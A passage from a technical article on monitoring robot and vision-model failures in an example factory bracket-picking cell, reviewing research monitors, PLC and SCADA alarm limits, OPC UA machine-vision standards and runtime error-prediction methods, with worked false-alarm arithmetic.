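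STATE16's founder and chief executive, Or, wrote the paper under the company's name, and so may have a commercial interest in the idea that robots need such a check. The paper is a literature review without experiments. It offers a precise vocabulary but no evidence of how often these failures happen or how many a check would stop.

### Monitors that use the model's plans and internal values

A VLA has no list of objects to check, so its monitors differ from those for detectors. Agia and colleagues' Sentinel runs two monitors in parallel. Each time the policy replans, the first monitor scores how much the planned movements have changed from the previous plan over the period both plans cover. If the robot heads for one bracket, then another, then back, the score rises above a threshold set from successful runs.

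A robot can also fail while its plans stay steady, for example by standing still. Sentinel's second monitor is a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and video. It receives a description of the task and a video of the run, and checks whether the robot is making progress.

Agia reports that the two monitors together detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks, such as closing a box and tucking in a chair. The tests used diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into a movement plan, rather than VLA models. The 97% should be read alongside the false alarm rate, because a monitor that raised an alarm in every run would detect every failure.

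Park and colleagues later tested Sentinel's first monitor on VLA models. With OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 67% on familiar tasks and 62% on new ones; with π0, another VLA, the figures were 62% and 49%. Park's team left out the second monitor and was comparing the first with their own method, so these results don't contradict Agia's. They do suggest that the 97% may not carry over to other policies and tasks.

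Neither monitor reliably detects the wrong-hand bracket. If the VLA steadily moves the robot toward that bracket, its successive plans agree and the first monitor's score stays low. The second monitor can help only if its vision-language model can tell the two brackets apart in the video.

Park and colleagues propose Hide-and-Seek, a method that uses the VLA's embeddings, which are lists of numbers its layers compute before it returns a movement. A small separate network takes these embeddings and returns a failure score between 0 and 1 at each step. To train it, someone has to label each recorded run as a success or a failure, but doesn't have to mark when the failure began. The training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. It then treats the sharpest rise in a failed run's scores as the start of the failure and pushes the scores after it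 above those before it.

The real-robot test used one arm and a VLA called π0.5. Four tasks involved coloured cubes, with 98 successful and 62 failed runs, and four involved kitchen items, with 102 successful and 58 failed runs. All the failures came from the policy itself, without anyone disturbing the robot. The monitor was trained on some of the runs. On the remaining runs of the same tasks, its balanced accuracy was 97% for both groups. On a task it had not trained on, its balanced accuracy was 91% for the cubes and 97% for the kitchen items. In simulation, the figures ranged from 71% to 89%.

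Park and colleagues report only this average, but a factory would also need the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs with no false alarm. A balanced accuracy of 91% could mean that the monitor detected every failure but raised a false alarm in 17% of successful runs, or that it raised no false alarms but missed 17% of failures.

The thresholds would probably cause many false alarms. Park and colleagues set them from successful runs with conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps the share of successful runs with false alarms within a chosen limit, as long as new runs resemble the old ones. They average their results over limits of 15%, 20% and 25%. In the bracket cell, a rate of 15% would mean about 1,440 false alarms a day, or one every 40 seconds. A lower limit would reduce the number of alarms but delay the detection of failures.

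Hide-and-Seek takes about a millisecond per step. Park and colleagues also tested a vision-language model, which took 2.3 seconds per judgement and scored 71%, against 84% for Hide-and-Seek on the same tasks. At 6 seconds per pick, the vision-language model could complete only two judgements before the bracket was in the fixture.

### Monitors that follow the objects and the task

Robot-WATCHDOG monitors the objects rather than the control model. A vision-language model labels the objects in the first image, and tracking software then records the positions of the objects and the gripper. The more accurate of its two scoring methods measures how far each object strays from its path in recorded demonstrations and whether pairs of objects move together as they did in those demonstrations. In a correct cycle, the gripper and a left-hand bracket move together to the left-hand nest. If the gripper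 carries a right-hand bracket there instead, the score should rise even though the arm moves normally.

Rolland and colleagues tested the method on four tasks from BotFails, a public collection of robot failures, and on two new tasks with 21 and 51 test runs. They counted detections and false alarms per time step, not per run.

| Task | Failure steps detected | False alarms in normal steps |
|---|---|---|
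| Table setting (BotFails) | 70% | 12% |
| Dish storing (BotFails) | 73% | 20% |
| Vegetable sorting (BotFails) | 100% | 14% |
| Groceries sorting (BotFails) | 77% | 3% |
| Table setting (new, 21 runs) | 95% | 8% |
| Waste sorting on a conveyor (new, 51 runs) | 55% | 10% |

The new table-setting videos have 15 images a second, so a rate of 8% means more than one falsely flagged image per second on average, although these images probably come in clusters. The figures are averages over settings that nominally allow at least one false alarm in 80% to 95% of normal runs. The method balanced detections and false alarms better at settings that nominally allow this in 5% to 15% of normal runs.

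The method depends on correct labels from the first image. In a separate test, the vision-language model mislabelled some objects in 1.8% of cases, nine times the error rate assumed for the bracket cell. Labelling also took 7 seconds, longer than a whole pick. The method records only the centre of each object, so it would not detect a bracket loaded back to front.

*RoboMonitor* comes closest to factory work. Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Siemens, trained a vision-language model to follow a task using only the instruction and the camera images. At each step, the model outputs the current phase of the task, such as picking or placing, and the probabilities that the robot has failed or finished. They first trained parts of the model on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings so that it would need fewer labelled examples later.

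In the real trials, one robot arm picked up a reel and handed it to a second arm, which placed it in a tote. RoboMonitor detected 15 of the 18 failure events in 40 trials. The robots then tried to recover and succeeded in 13 of the 15 cases. They completed 35 of the 40 trials, and no false alarm triggered a recovery. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, RoboMonitor detected 11 of 12 failure events, again with no false recoveries.

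These samples are too small to give precise rates. If the events are independent, detecting 15 of 18 is compatible with a true detection rate between about 59% and 96%. Zero false alarms in 40 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, which would mean nearly 700 false alarms a day in the bracket cell.

Ajith and colleagues also ran a harder test on 66 recorded runs of four tasks. The model named the correct phase about 93% of the time, whether it had trained on 52 or 100 labelled runs. Its average precision for failures, a score lowered by both missed failures and false alarms, was only 46% with 52 labelled runs and 72% with 100. Failures were therefore much harder to recognise than phases, and a plant using such a monitor would have to collect and label examples of its own failures.

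### From laboratory trials to production

The number of factories using VLA models in production in 2026 is uncertain. Agia wrote in March 2026 that VLA models cover only a small fraction of the behaviours that general-purpose use would require, and that they fall well short of human reliability. According to Agia, changes in lighting, an object's shape or position, or the wording of an instruction can still make them fail.

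The success rates in the monitoring studies support this view. In Park and colleagues' tests, the VLA models completed between 40% and 84% of simulated runs and just over 60% of runs on the real robot, whereas the bracket cell acts on a correct result in 99.8% of picks. The gap probably overstates how weak VLA models are, because the researchers adapted the real robot's model with only 25 demonstrations per task, and studying failures requires policies that fail. Even so, a model that failed in four of ten picks could not run a production cell.

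Frequent failures in laboratory tests also make a monitor look more useful than it would be in a factory. Suppose a monitor detects 83% of failures and raises a false alarm on only 1% of good picks. The bracket cell has about 19 wrong results and 9,581 good picks a day, so the monitor would raise about 16 correct alarms and 96 false ones, and only one alarm in seven would be real. In a laboratory where 40% of runs fail, 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

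The tasks also differ from factory work. Many of the objects were toys, food or tableware, which are easier to tell apart than two mirror-image brackets. The reel-packing trials used a real industrial task, but software chose among separate skills, so the trials do not show how well RoboMonitor would follow a single VLA controlling the whole task. Forty trials is also a small sample, equal to only four minutes of picking in the bracket cell.

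A plant could measure the false alarm rate itself by running a monitor for a day without letting it stop the robot. Measuring the detection rate would take much longer, because at most 19 silent failures occur in a day and someone would have to find them by checking the finished assemblies.

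## Why PLC and SCADA monitoring does not register a misdetection

Most robot cells have two layers of monitoring. The PLC checks every exchange with the vision system, and SCADA collects alarms, cycle times and counts from the PLC. Together they reveal a dead camera or a stuck clamp within seconds, but they don't register when the model labels a right-hand bracket as left-hand.

### The handshake, signal by signal

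The PLC and the vision system coordinate each cycle through a handshake, a fixed exchange of signals. Most of these signals are single bits. Names and timing differ between manufacturers, so the ones here are invented for the example cell.

When the arm is clear of the camera's view, the PLC sets the *trigger* bit to 1. The vision system sets *busy* to 1, and the PLC sends no second trigger while the camera records and the model computes. After 850 ms the vision system writes its result into the data fields, sets *result ready* to 1 and returns *busy* to 0. The PLC copies the data and resets the trigger, and the vision system clears *result ready* for the next cycle.

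Two other bits report on the equipment. The *fault* bit changes to 1 if the vision system can't operate, for example because the camera doesn't respond or the model file fails to load. The *heartbeat* bit switches between 0 and 1 every 500 ms while the communication software is running.

The data fields hold the result. *Part found* is 1 if the vision system has detected a bracket for the robot to pick. *Class* is 1 for a left-hand bracket and 2 for a right-hand one. The coordinates give the bracket's position and rotation.

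The table follows one right-hand bracket through three possible cycles.

| Signal | Correct cycle | Wrong class | Wrong pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 1 at 0 ms | 1 at 0 ms | 1 at 0 ms |
| Busy | 1 from 10 to 850 ms | 1 from 10 to 850 ms | 1 from 10 to 850 ms |
| Heartbeat | Changes every 500 ms | Changes every 500 ms | Changes every 500 ms |
| Fault | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result ready | 1 at 850 ms | 1 at 850 ms | 1 at 850 ms |
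| Part found | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Class | 2 (right) | 1 (left) | 2 (right) |
| Position x, y, z | 312, 145, 88 mm | 312, 145, 88 mm | 312, 145, 88 mm |
| Rotation in the bin | 34° | 34° | 214° |
| What happens to the bracket | Right-hand nest, correct way round | Left-hand nest | Right-hand nest, back to front |

In the second cycle, the vision system sends the same signals it would send for a real left-hand bracket in the same place. A check that uses only these signals therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. In practice, cycles differ by a few milliseconds and a wrong label often shifts the coordinates slightly, but correct results vary in the same way.

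If the model misses the last brackets in the bin, *part found* changes to 0, exactly as it does for an empty bin.

### What the PLC can check

A PLC program usually tests whether the vision system answered, whether it answered in time, and whether the values lie within a permitted range. In the example cell, the PLC accepts a result only if all of these conditions hold:

- The heartbeat has changed within the last two seconds.
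- The fault bit is 0.
- The result arrived within 2,000 ms of the trigger.
- The job number in the result matches the one the PLC sent.
- The class is 1 or 2.
- The position lies inside the bin.

The range check can stop large errors. If the camera covers an area of 720 by 540 mm and the bin measures 600 by 400 mm, the bin fills about 62% of the image, so the check would reject about 38% of phantom objects if they appeared at random positions. Reflections on the bin floor always pass. An 8 mm position error also passes unless the bracket lies within 8 mm of the permitted limit. The class check rejects values such as 0 or 3, but a wrong label passes because it is always one of the two permitted values.

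None of these conditions compares the result with the actual bracket, because the PLC has no other information about the bracket. In the example cell, only the camera can distinguish a left-hand bracket from a right-hand one. The gripper reports the same width for both.

A PLC can detect a wrong result if it has independent information to check it against. If each bin holds only one kind of bracket, the PLC can compare the detected class with the production order and stop when they differ. It can also compare each position with the previous one. Because the robot has just removed a bracket, a second result with the same coordinates to a tenth of a millimetre suggests that the vision system has processed an old image. In a mixed bin, however, the next bracket can be left-hand or right-hand, so the PLC can't use the production order to check which one the robot is holding.

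### How the alarm standards define an alarm

ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, are closely related standards for alarm management. Both define an alarm as an audible or visible signal that alerts an operator to an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response.

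A wrong-hand bracket arguably meets this definition, since it is an abnormal condition and someone should respond. But software can raise an alarm only if an engineer has expressed the condition as a comparison. For a measured quantity, the comparison is usually:

alarm if |measured value − expected value| > tolerance

If the clamp should close at 6.0 bar with a tolerance of 0.5 bar and the sensor measures 5.2 bar, SCADA shows an alarm because the 0.8 bar difference exceeds the tolerance. Other alarms compare a value with a fixed limit, or a switch's position with its expected position. The fault bit is checked in the same way as the switch, with an expected value of 0.

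For the bracket's class, the reported value is "left". The expected value would be the bracket's actual handedness, which no device has measured. If an engineer used the vision result for both values, the difference would always be zero.

SCADA software often receives alarms through OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial devices from different manufacturers. IEC's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2020) specifies the format of these alarms and follows ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. The next edition, IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2026), covers ways to acknowledge, suppress and shelve (temporarily hide) them. These functions apply only after a device has raised an alarm, so they can't help with a misdetection that no device has recognised.

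A plant could instead raise an alarm whenever the confidence score is low. If 5% of correct picks score below 0.80, an alarm at that level would sound 480 times a day for correct picks alone, or about once every two minutes. An operator would soon shelve it, and wrong detections with high confidence scores would still not trigger it.

### OPC 40100: what a vision system has to report

Most vision systems report to a PLC or SCADA system through their manufacturer's own signals, and the manuals rarely explain the reasoning behind them. The OPC Foundation's *OPC UA for Machine Vision* (2019), also known as OPC 40100, is a public specification of what manufacturers agreed a vision system should report.

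The OPC Foundation's *ObjectTypes for Vision System State Handling* defines four main states for a vision system. The system is *Preoperational* after power-up, *Halted* when it is safe to switch off, *Operational* during normal work and in *Error* when a fault interrupts that work. Within *Operational*, it is *Initialized* while it loads its settings and *Ready* when it can accept a job. It then enters *SingleExecution* for one job or *ContinuousExecution* for a constant stream of images.

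In the bracket cell, a pick would begin with the vision system in the *Ready* state. The PLC calls the StartSingleJob method, and the vision system changes to *SingleExecution* and sends a JobStarted event with a job number. It may send an AcquisitionDone event when the camera has finished. When the list of brackets is available, it sends ResultReady.

The return to *Ready* means only that the vision system has the resources for another job. According to the OPC Foundation, it is unrelated to whether the previous job produced a result. The specification even allows a vision system to do "completely different things or nothing at all" in *SingleExecution*. Regular alternation between *Ready* and *SingleExecution* on a SCADA screen is therefore evidence only that the sequence is working.

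Every ResultReady event must include a result state, a job number, a result number, the time, and the identifiers of the settings in use. The OPC Foundation defines these codes for the result state:

| Code | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Set by the manufacturer | Depends on the application |
| 0 | Undefined | Starting value, or an error when someone retrieves the result |
| 1 | Completed | Processing was carried out correctly |
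| 2 | Processing | Processing has not finished |
| 3 | Aborted | Processing stopped early |
| 4 | Failed | Processing failed in some way |

"Completed" means only that the calculation ran as intended, so the wrong-hand bracket gets code 1, as a correct pick does. An empty list would normally get code 1 too, although the specification has no separate rule for empty results.

The content of the result is optional, and the OPC Foundation leaves its structure to each application. A manufacturer may send the class, the pose and a confidence score, or only a pass/fail signal. When the specification was released, Quality Magazine reported that the standard treats the contents of settings and results as black boxes. This makes sense for a standard that has to cover everything from barcode readers to textile inspection, but a general-purpose SCADA program therefore has no predefined way to find a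 confidence score or check whether there is one.

### Whether a wrong or empty result can trigger the Error state

Under OPC 40100, a vision system enters the *Error* state only after it has detected an error itself. The OPC Foundation's *System States and Conditions for the Vision System* leaves error detection outside the standard and advises manufacturers to use the *Error* state only when it is unavoidable. A wrong result doesn't meet these conditions, because the vision system hasn't detected an error and can keep working.

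The specification doesn't forbid a manufacturer from adding a check. A vision system may enter *Error* if an error means it "cannot – or should not – continue". A manufacturer could therefore stop the cell after, say, three empty lists in a row if a scale under the bin still measures weight, which would be evidence that parts remain.

A message is usually a better choice than the *Error* state. The OPC Foundation defines five classes of message and gives each a severity range. The examples in the last column are invented.

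| Class | Severity | Must the PLC or another client acknowledge it? | Possible example in the bracket cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic information | 1–200 | No | The detector discarded a candidate with a score of 0.46 |
| Information | 201–400 | No | A user loaded new settings |
| Warning | 401–600 | Optional | The best bracket scored only 0.52 |
| Error | 601–800 | Yes | One image failed to arrive |
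| Persistent error | 801–1,000 | Yes, and a confirmation is also mandatory | The lens needs cleaning |

A warning can include the job and result numbers, so an engineer could later find the exact pick. But diagnostic messages, the least severe class, never reach SCADA by default. The recommended setting at system start suppresses all of them, including the one about the discarded bracket, because large numbers can slow the vision system down.

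The OPC Foundation illustrates the process with a dirty lens. The vision system detects the dirt and asks for cleaning, but the operator presses the confirmation button without reading the message. The system then takes a test image, finds that the lens is still dirty, and sends a new request. This works because the manufacturer has built in a test for dirt. If a thin film of oil passes the test but makes the model confuse left-hand and right-hand brackets more often, no message appears.

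If a PLC requests a recipe (the specification's term for settings) that doesn't exist, the vision system reports a warning because the name isn't on its list. A valid name for the wrong product would pass this check, and the bracket cell could then look for the wrong part for a whole shift without triggering a message.

Other vendors' error states are similar. Beckhoff's *Vision device in the ERROR state*, a help page for its vision software on PLCs, describes wrong links between software components and commands sent in the wrong state. Both are configuration errors that the software can detect without any information about the parts in front of the camera.

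### What Part 2 monitors

The second part of the OPC Foundation's *OPC UA for Machine Vision* (2024), subtitled "Asset Management and Condition Monitoring", covers the condition of the equipment. It divides a vision system into items such as image sensors, lenses, lamps, cables, computers and software.

Each item must have an identification, but its maintenance and health data are optional. The OPC Foundation's *OPC Machine Vision Common Types* lists the health data as temperature, remaining lifetime, operating state, a general health status and related alarms. The maintenance data include the date of the last calibration, a flag for when recalibration is due, and a counter of operating cycles. None of these common fields records whether a result was correct.

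Part 2 can still help explain errors that someone has found by other means. The OPC Foundation describes a production engineer who follows changes in processing times, recipes, software and hardware over the life of the system. If wrong-hand brackets began to appear one afternoon and someone had replaced a lamp at noon that day, these records could connect the two. They are less useful when someone has knocked a camera, because the date of the last calibration stays the same, and the calibration flag may too unless the vision system can measure the shift.

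The operating state can also hide a misdetection. OPC 40100 uses six categories from SEMI E10, a standard for measuring equipment reliability. "Production" means the vision system is working on a job, and "unscheduled downtime" covers failures and repairs. A cell that runs for 16 hours and puts 19 brackets in the wrong place has no unscheduled downtime, so its reliability report would show no problem.

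### What gets lost between the vision system and SCADA

The vision system has far more information about a pick than SCADA receives. It has the image, the rejected candidates, the scores for both hands, and the fit between the design model and the measured surface. Much of this never reaches the PLC.

Data volume is one reason a PLC does not register a misdetection. A greyscale image of 1,440 by 1,080 pixels takes about 1.6 MB, and distance data at four bytes per pixel add 6.2 MB. At 9,600 picks a day, the bracket cell produces about 75 GB. A detection result with a class and six coordinates takes about 30 bytes, which adds up to less than 0.3 MB a day. A PLC needs only the result to run the robot, and its memory is far too small for the images.

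The vision system often doesn't send the PLC a confidence score, because the PLC program doesn't need it once the threshold has been applied. The score would add only four bytes, but SCADA can't record it unless someone has reserved a data field for it. Recording the scores would be of limited help because a model can be confidently wrong, but a fall in them could indicate a change in the light.

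A historian, the database in which SCADA stores past values, can remove more detail. Many plants save space by keeping only averages of older data, and a daily average can hide the effect of half an hour of sunlight on the confidence scores, just as it can hide the effect on the error rate. If the scores normally average 0.940 and fall to 0.800 during that half-hour, the hourly average is 0.870, which would stand out on a chart, but the daily average is still 0.936.

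Production counters can record a misdetection as a good cycle. In the example cell, the PLC adds one to the good count when the robot has placed a bracket and the fault bit is still 0. After a day with 19 silent failures, the counter shows 9,600 good cycles, although only 9,581 (99.8%) were good. When a worker finds a wrong bracket at the assembly station an hour later, the reject is added to that station's count, and the robot cell's record stays at 100%.

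An engineer needs an identifier to connect the two records. Brackets in a bin have no serial numbers, but OPC 40100 requires a job number with every result. If the PLC stores this number with the finished assembly, an engineer can trace a rejected assembly back to the pick and, if the vision system kept it, the image.

### What PLC and SCADA data can still show

Misdetections can affect signals that plants already record, even when no single value is abnormal.

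| Signal | Misdetections that can affect it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Times the gripper closes on nothing | Phantom objects, wrong positions | Worn fingers, oily parts |
| Brackets picked from each bin | Missed objects | Bins that the supplier filled less |
| Stops because of excessive force | Wrong poses, missed neighbouring parts | A bent bin wall |
| Rejects at the assembly station | Wrong classes, wrong poses | Badly made brackets, a worker's mistake |

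The retry count is often the first measure to change when misdetections increase. Many PLC programs respond to an empty gripper by taking a new image and trying again, without raising an alarm. At 600 attempts an hour, a normal failure rate of 2% produces about 12 retries. A rise to 24 in one hour is unlikely to be chance, and SCADA can display it if the PLC counts retries separately.

Missed objects can lower the number of brackets picked per bin. If every bin arrives with 40 brackets and the model starts missing three of them, the count falls to 37. The cell then uses about 259 bins a day instead of 240, and a purchasing department might notice the missing brackets before the maintenance team does.

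Misclassifications hardly affect any signal inside the cell. If they became three times as common, the retries, force readings and cycle time could all stay the same, and the increase would appear only in the rejects, after a delay. An engineer can correct for the delay if the records are timestamped. For example, a cluster of rejects between 15:00 and 15:30 points to picks made about an hour earlier, when the sun may have been shining into the bin. A later section explains how control charts separate such changes from chance.

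More advanced software at the SCADA level has the same limitation. A model that detects unusual patterns in PLC data may flag a rise in retries sooner than a person would, but it can't distinguish the correct cycle from the wrong ones in the handshake table unless it also receives other data about the bracket.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Government agencies have begun to address these problems in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology is the hardware and software that control physical equipment, including PLCs and SCADA.

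The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as dams and water treatment plants, so a bracket factory would usually fall outside its audience. It doesn't specifically cover robot cells or include measurements of how well its recommended steps work, but several of those steps fit the bracket cell.

The agencies warn of model drift, their term for a loss of accuracy over time because of distribution shift, and mention changes to the production process as a possible cause. In the bracket cell, a supplier's new surface coating could cause drift without any change to the robot or the model.

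They recommend logging a model's inputs and outputs. For the bracket cell, this means saving the images as well as the results. An hour of images takes about 4.7 GB, so the vision computer could easily store a full day of them. That would give a worker time to find a wrong bracket and an engineer time to retrieve its image. If only the PLC signals were logged, the log would include the wrong result, but nobody could tell from it that the result was wrong.

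Operators should also know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the number of false positives compares with the number of real events. As the calculation for the control-model monitors showed, when real failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. CISA and its partners add that alarm errors can distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

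The guidance's monitoring example concerns a model that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. The model can only read data and make recommendations. A statistical check flags unusual predictions, and the operators' screens show the results. A bracket model has a more direct effect because the robot acts on its output within seconds. The agencies urge caution with such systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise keeping a person involved in decisions. At one pick every 6 seconds, a person can't reasonably approve each result, but could approve a restart after an unusual number of rejects.

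Finally, the agencies advise operators to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI if the model's performance or safety falls too low. In the bracket cell, the threshold could be more than five rejects in an hour at the assembly station. With 19 wrong results a day, the average is at most about 1.2 an hour, so independent errors would exceed the threshold by chance only about once in six weeks of operation. The threshold would not shorten the hour's delay before a reject appears.

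The plant also needs a way to run the cell without the model. A robot on a fixed path can't pick brackets from a jumbled bin, so a mechanical feeder would have to present each bracket in the same position, or a person would have to load the fixture by hand. If neither is available, the plant can't stop using the model without stopping the cell.

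## Software monitors that predict a detector's mistakes

A PLC can't raise an alarm about a wrong-hand bracket because it receives no signal showing which hand the bracket really is. A runtime monitor is software that estimates during operation whether a model's current output is reliable. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes such monitors as running in parallel with the network. A monitor doesn't have the right answer either, so it must rely on indirect signs of a mistake.

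### What a monitor can read

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when a detection's confidence score is low. It can catch a bracket with similar scores for left and right, or a faint reflection that barely passed the detection threshold, but it can't catch a bracket the detector missed, because a missed bracket has no score.

A detector's confidence can even be higher when it has missed an object. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a detector that finds cars, cyclists and pedestrians in laser scans of roads. One of their baselines predicted a missed object when the highest confidence score in a scan was low. Its AUROC, here the chance that a monitor ranks a scan with a missed object above one without, was 43.6%, worse than guessing. The likely reason is that scans with missed objects contain more objects, so at least one of them tends to score highly. The same could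 happen with a full bin of brackets.

Other monitors measure how far an image lies from the training data. They store the features that the network computed for its training images and apply the nearest-neighbour rule to each new image x:

alarm if ‖z(x) − z(k)‖ > t

Here z(x) is the list of features for the new image, scaled to length 1, z(k) is the k-th closest stored list, and t is a threshold set on good images. Zimmermann and colleagues used the fifth-closest image in one of their baselines. With t at 0.35, a new image whose fifth-closest stored image is 0.21 away triggers no alarm, but a part from another order might be 0.60 away and trigger one. The rule is suited to detecting foreign parts, new lighting and dirty lenses. It doesn't help when an ordinary-looking bracket gets the wrong label. In the road test, a version with 50 neighbours reached an AUROC of 61.7%.

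A plant can also run several models and compare their results, which can reveal a missed or phantom object when one model lists a part that another does not. Rahman and colleagues report that ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, have repeatedly performed well in comparisons of uncertainty estimates. Suppose two bracket models each mislabel one bracket in 500. If their mistakes were independent, both would mislabel the same bracket once in 250,000 picks, or about once in 26 days. But both models receive the same image, so glare that hides the edge distinguishing left from right brackets affects both. If a technician swapped the labels in their shared training data, both models will output the wrong hand every time.

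A monitor can also compare successive images. One method in Rahman and colleagues' survey tracks each object through a video and treats a gap in its track as a possible miss. The bracket cell takes only one image per pick, but most brackets stay where they are between picks. If a bracket disappears from the list of detections, changes handedness or turns by 180 degrees while the robot works at the other end of the bin, the detector may have made a mistake. This check misses errors that repeat in every image.

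The last kind of monitor is a second model trained on the detector's past mistakes. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, ran a finished detector on labelled driving images that it had not trained on. They marked an image as an error if the detector had missed at least one vehicle or person, then trained a small network to predict this mark from features in several of the detector's layers. Unseen images matter because a detector makes unusually few mistakes on its training data.

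On one large driving collection, this monitor missed 13% of the error images from a detector called DETR, compared with 42% for a monitor that used only confidence scores. With another detector, the figures were 3% and 17%. On a smaller collection, this monitor did worse than the confidence-only one for DETR, missing 21% compared with 18%. These shares depend on the alarm threshold, and Keser and Knoll do not report how many good images each monitor flagged. Some of the apparent false alarms came from incomplete labels, because the detector had found distant vehicles and a bicycle that the labellers had left out.

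Yatbaz and colleagues developed a monitor that learns from past mistakes and uses four successive scans at a time. It summarises each feature channel in each scan by five numbers, such as the mean and maximum. Using four scans instead of one raised AUROC only slightly, from 68.6% to 70.4%.

| What the monitor reads | Misdetections it can catch | Misdetections it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Wrong classes with close scores, faint phantom objects | Missed objects, confident errors |
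| Distance from training data | Errors caused by foreign parts, new lighting or a dirty lens | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
| Several models | Any error that only one of them makes | Errors caused by a shared image or shared labels |
| Successive images | Objects that vanish, labels or poses that jump | Errors that repeat in every image |
| Past mistakes | Errors similar to those in its training set | New kinds of error |

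### Why an unfamiliar image is not the same as a mistake

Much of the research on monitors concerns out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs that differ from the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

scope of f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

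In this formula, f(x) is the model's result and Ω(x) is the correct one. A useful monitor flags inputs outside the scope, whether or not they resemble the training images. For example, the model may mislabel a left-hand bracket that looks like hundreds of training images because the hole that identifies it is in shadow. It might still correctly label a bracket whose new bluish coating makes it unlike any of those images.

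Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images. After they doubled the brightness of the images, it was right on 80.4%. Suppose half of a test set is ordinary and half is brightened, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar images flags the whole brightened half. It would catch 76% of the classifier's mistakes, but 80% of its alarms would be for images the classifier got right. In a factory, most images are ordinary. If one image in 100 were brightened, the same detector would catch only 3% of the mistakes.

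They also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images in 54 tests. In 18 of these, the unfamiliar images showed classes the model had never learned, which should suit such a detector best. In more than half of the 18, the detector still missed over 7% of the model's mistakes, all of them on familiar images.

According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), the usual benchmark scores for object detectors also can't measure when a detector ignores an unfamiliar object. In one group of test images, up to 59% had no detection above the threshold. A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show how a method handles missed objects.

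Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether three methods for recognising unfamiliar images could predict when a detector had missed a person. On ordinary photographs, AUROC was between 52.5% and 54.3%, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. On drawings, paintings and other unusual images, the nearest-neighbour method reached 68.9%, so unfamiliarity is a more useful sign of a missed person when the images really are unusual.

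### A test on an industrial sorting machine

The test closest to a production line used a prototype sorting machine. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) dropped small items such as nuts, grains, glass and stones past a camera and collected 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of item. They trained classifiers on four selections of food, such as seven kinds of almond product, and tested 22 methods for recognising items outside each selection.

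Krumpl and colleagues consider rejecting 5% of good items typically unacceptable in practice, so they also set each method to accept 99% of them. The table gives the share of unfamiliar items that three of the methods then accepted, averaged over the four selections and two types of network.

| Method | Other food let through | Non-food items let through |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, which checks how features vary together | 55% | 37% |
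| Nearest neighbour | 66% | 58% |
| Highest confidence score | 88% | 83% |

GRAM was the best of the 22 methods. It was far better at recognising artificially corrupted images, such as those from a failing camera, and missed only 2.4% of them. A plant could therefore expect such a monitor to catch corrupted images more reliably than foreign parts.

The machine also made the task easier than it would be in a bin. Each item fell separately in front of a plain blue background under constant light, whereas brackets in a bin overlap and shade each other. The test covered only unfamiliar items, so it does not show how many mistakes on familiar items a monitor would catch.

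### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

Zimmermann and colleagues at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, built Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP) to predict directly when the detector YOLOv8 misses a person. KGFP compares YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabelled images. YOLOv8 and DINO stay unchanged, and only the network that compares their features is trained.

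For each image, KGFP works as follows:

1. YOLOv8 computes features at three scales, for small, medium and large objects.
2. DINO computes an embedding of 768 numbers for the whole image.
3. A fusion network combines the three scales and relates them to DINO's embedding.
4. Two encoders reduce the YOLOv8 side and the DINO side to 64 numbers each, called a and b.
5. The software calculates the cosine of the angle between a and b and compares it with a threshold.

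The cosine score is:

score = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. KGFP accepts an image if its score is above 0.843 and otherwise treats it as unsafe. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost always score close to 0, so meaningless input should trigger a warning.

The agreement between the two sides comes from training. Zimmermann and colleagues labelled an image "unsafe" if YOLOv8 had missed at least one person and "safe" if it had found them all. A detection counted only if its confidence and its box's overlap with the true box were both at least 0.5. Training then raised the score for safe images and lowered it for unsafe ones. The 64,115 labelled images came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The researchers used 90% of them for training and 10% to set the threshold at which KGFP should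 wrongly reject 5% of safe images.

The main test used 2,693 other COCO photographs with 10,777 people. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the photographs and 84.5% of those in the photographs that KGFP accepted. Person recall, the share of people found, rose because KGFP removed photographs with missed people, not because YOLOv8 found more people. Person recall doesn't measure how many photographs KGFP rejected, which a plant would need to know before it let such a monitor stop a robot.

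The researchers then applied the same threshold to six sets of unusual images from a collection called COCO-O.

| Images | Person recall, all images (%) | Accepted by nearest neighbour (%) | Accepted by KGFP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3 | 65.1 | 84.5 |
| Bad weather | 66.1 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| Handmade objects | 31.5 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| Paintings | 29.7 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| Sketches | 24.9 | 32.7 | 29.5 |
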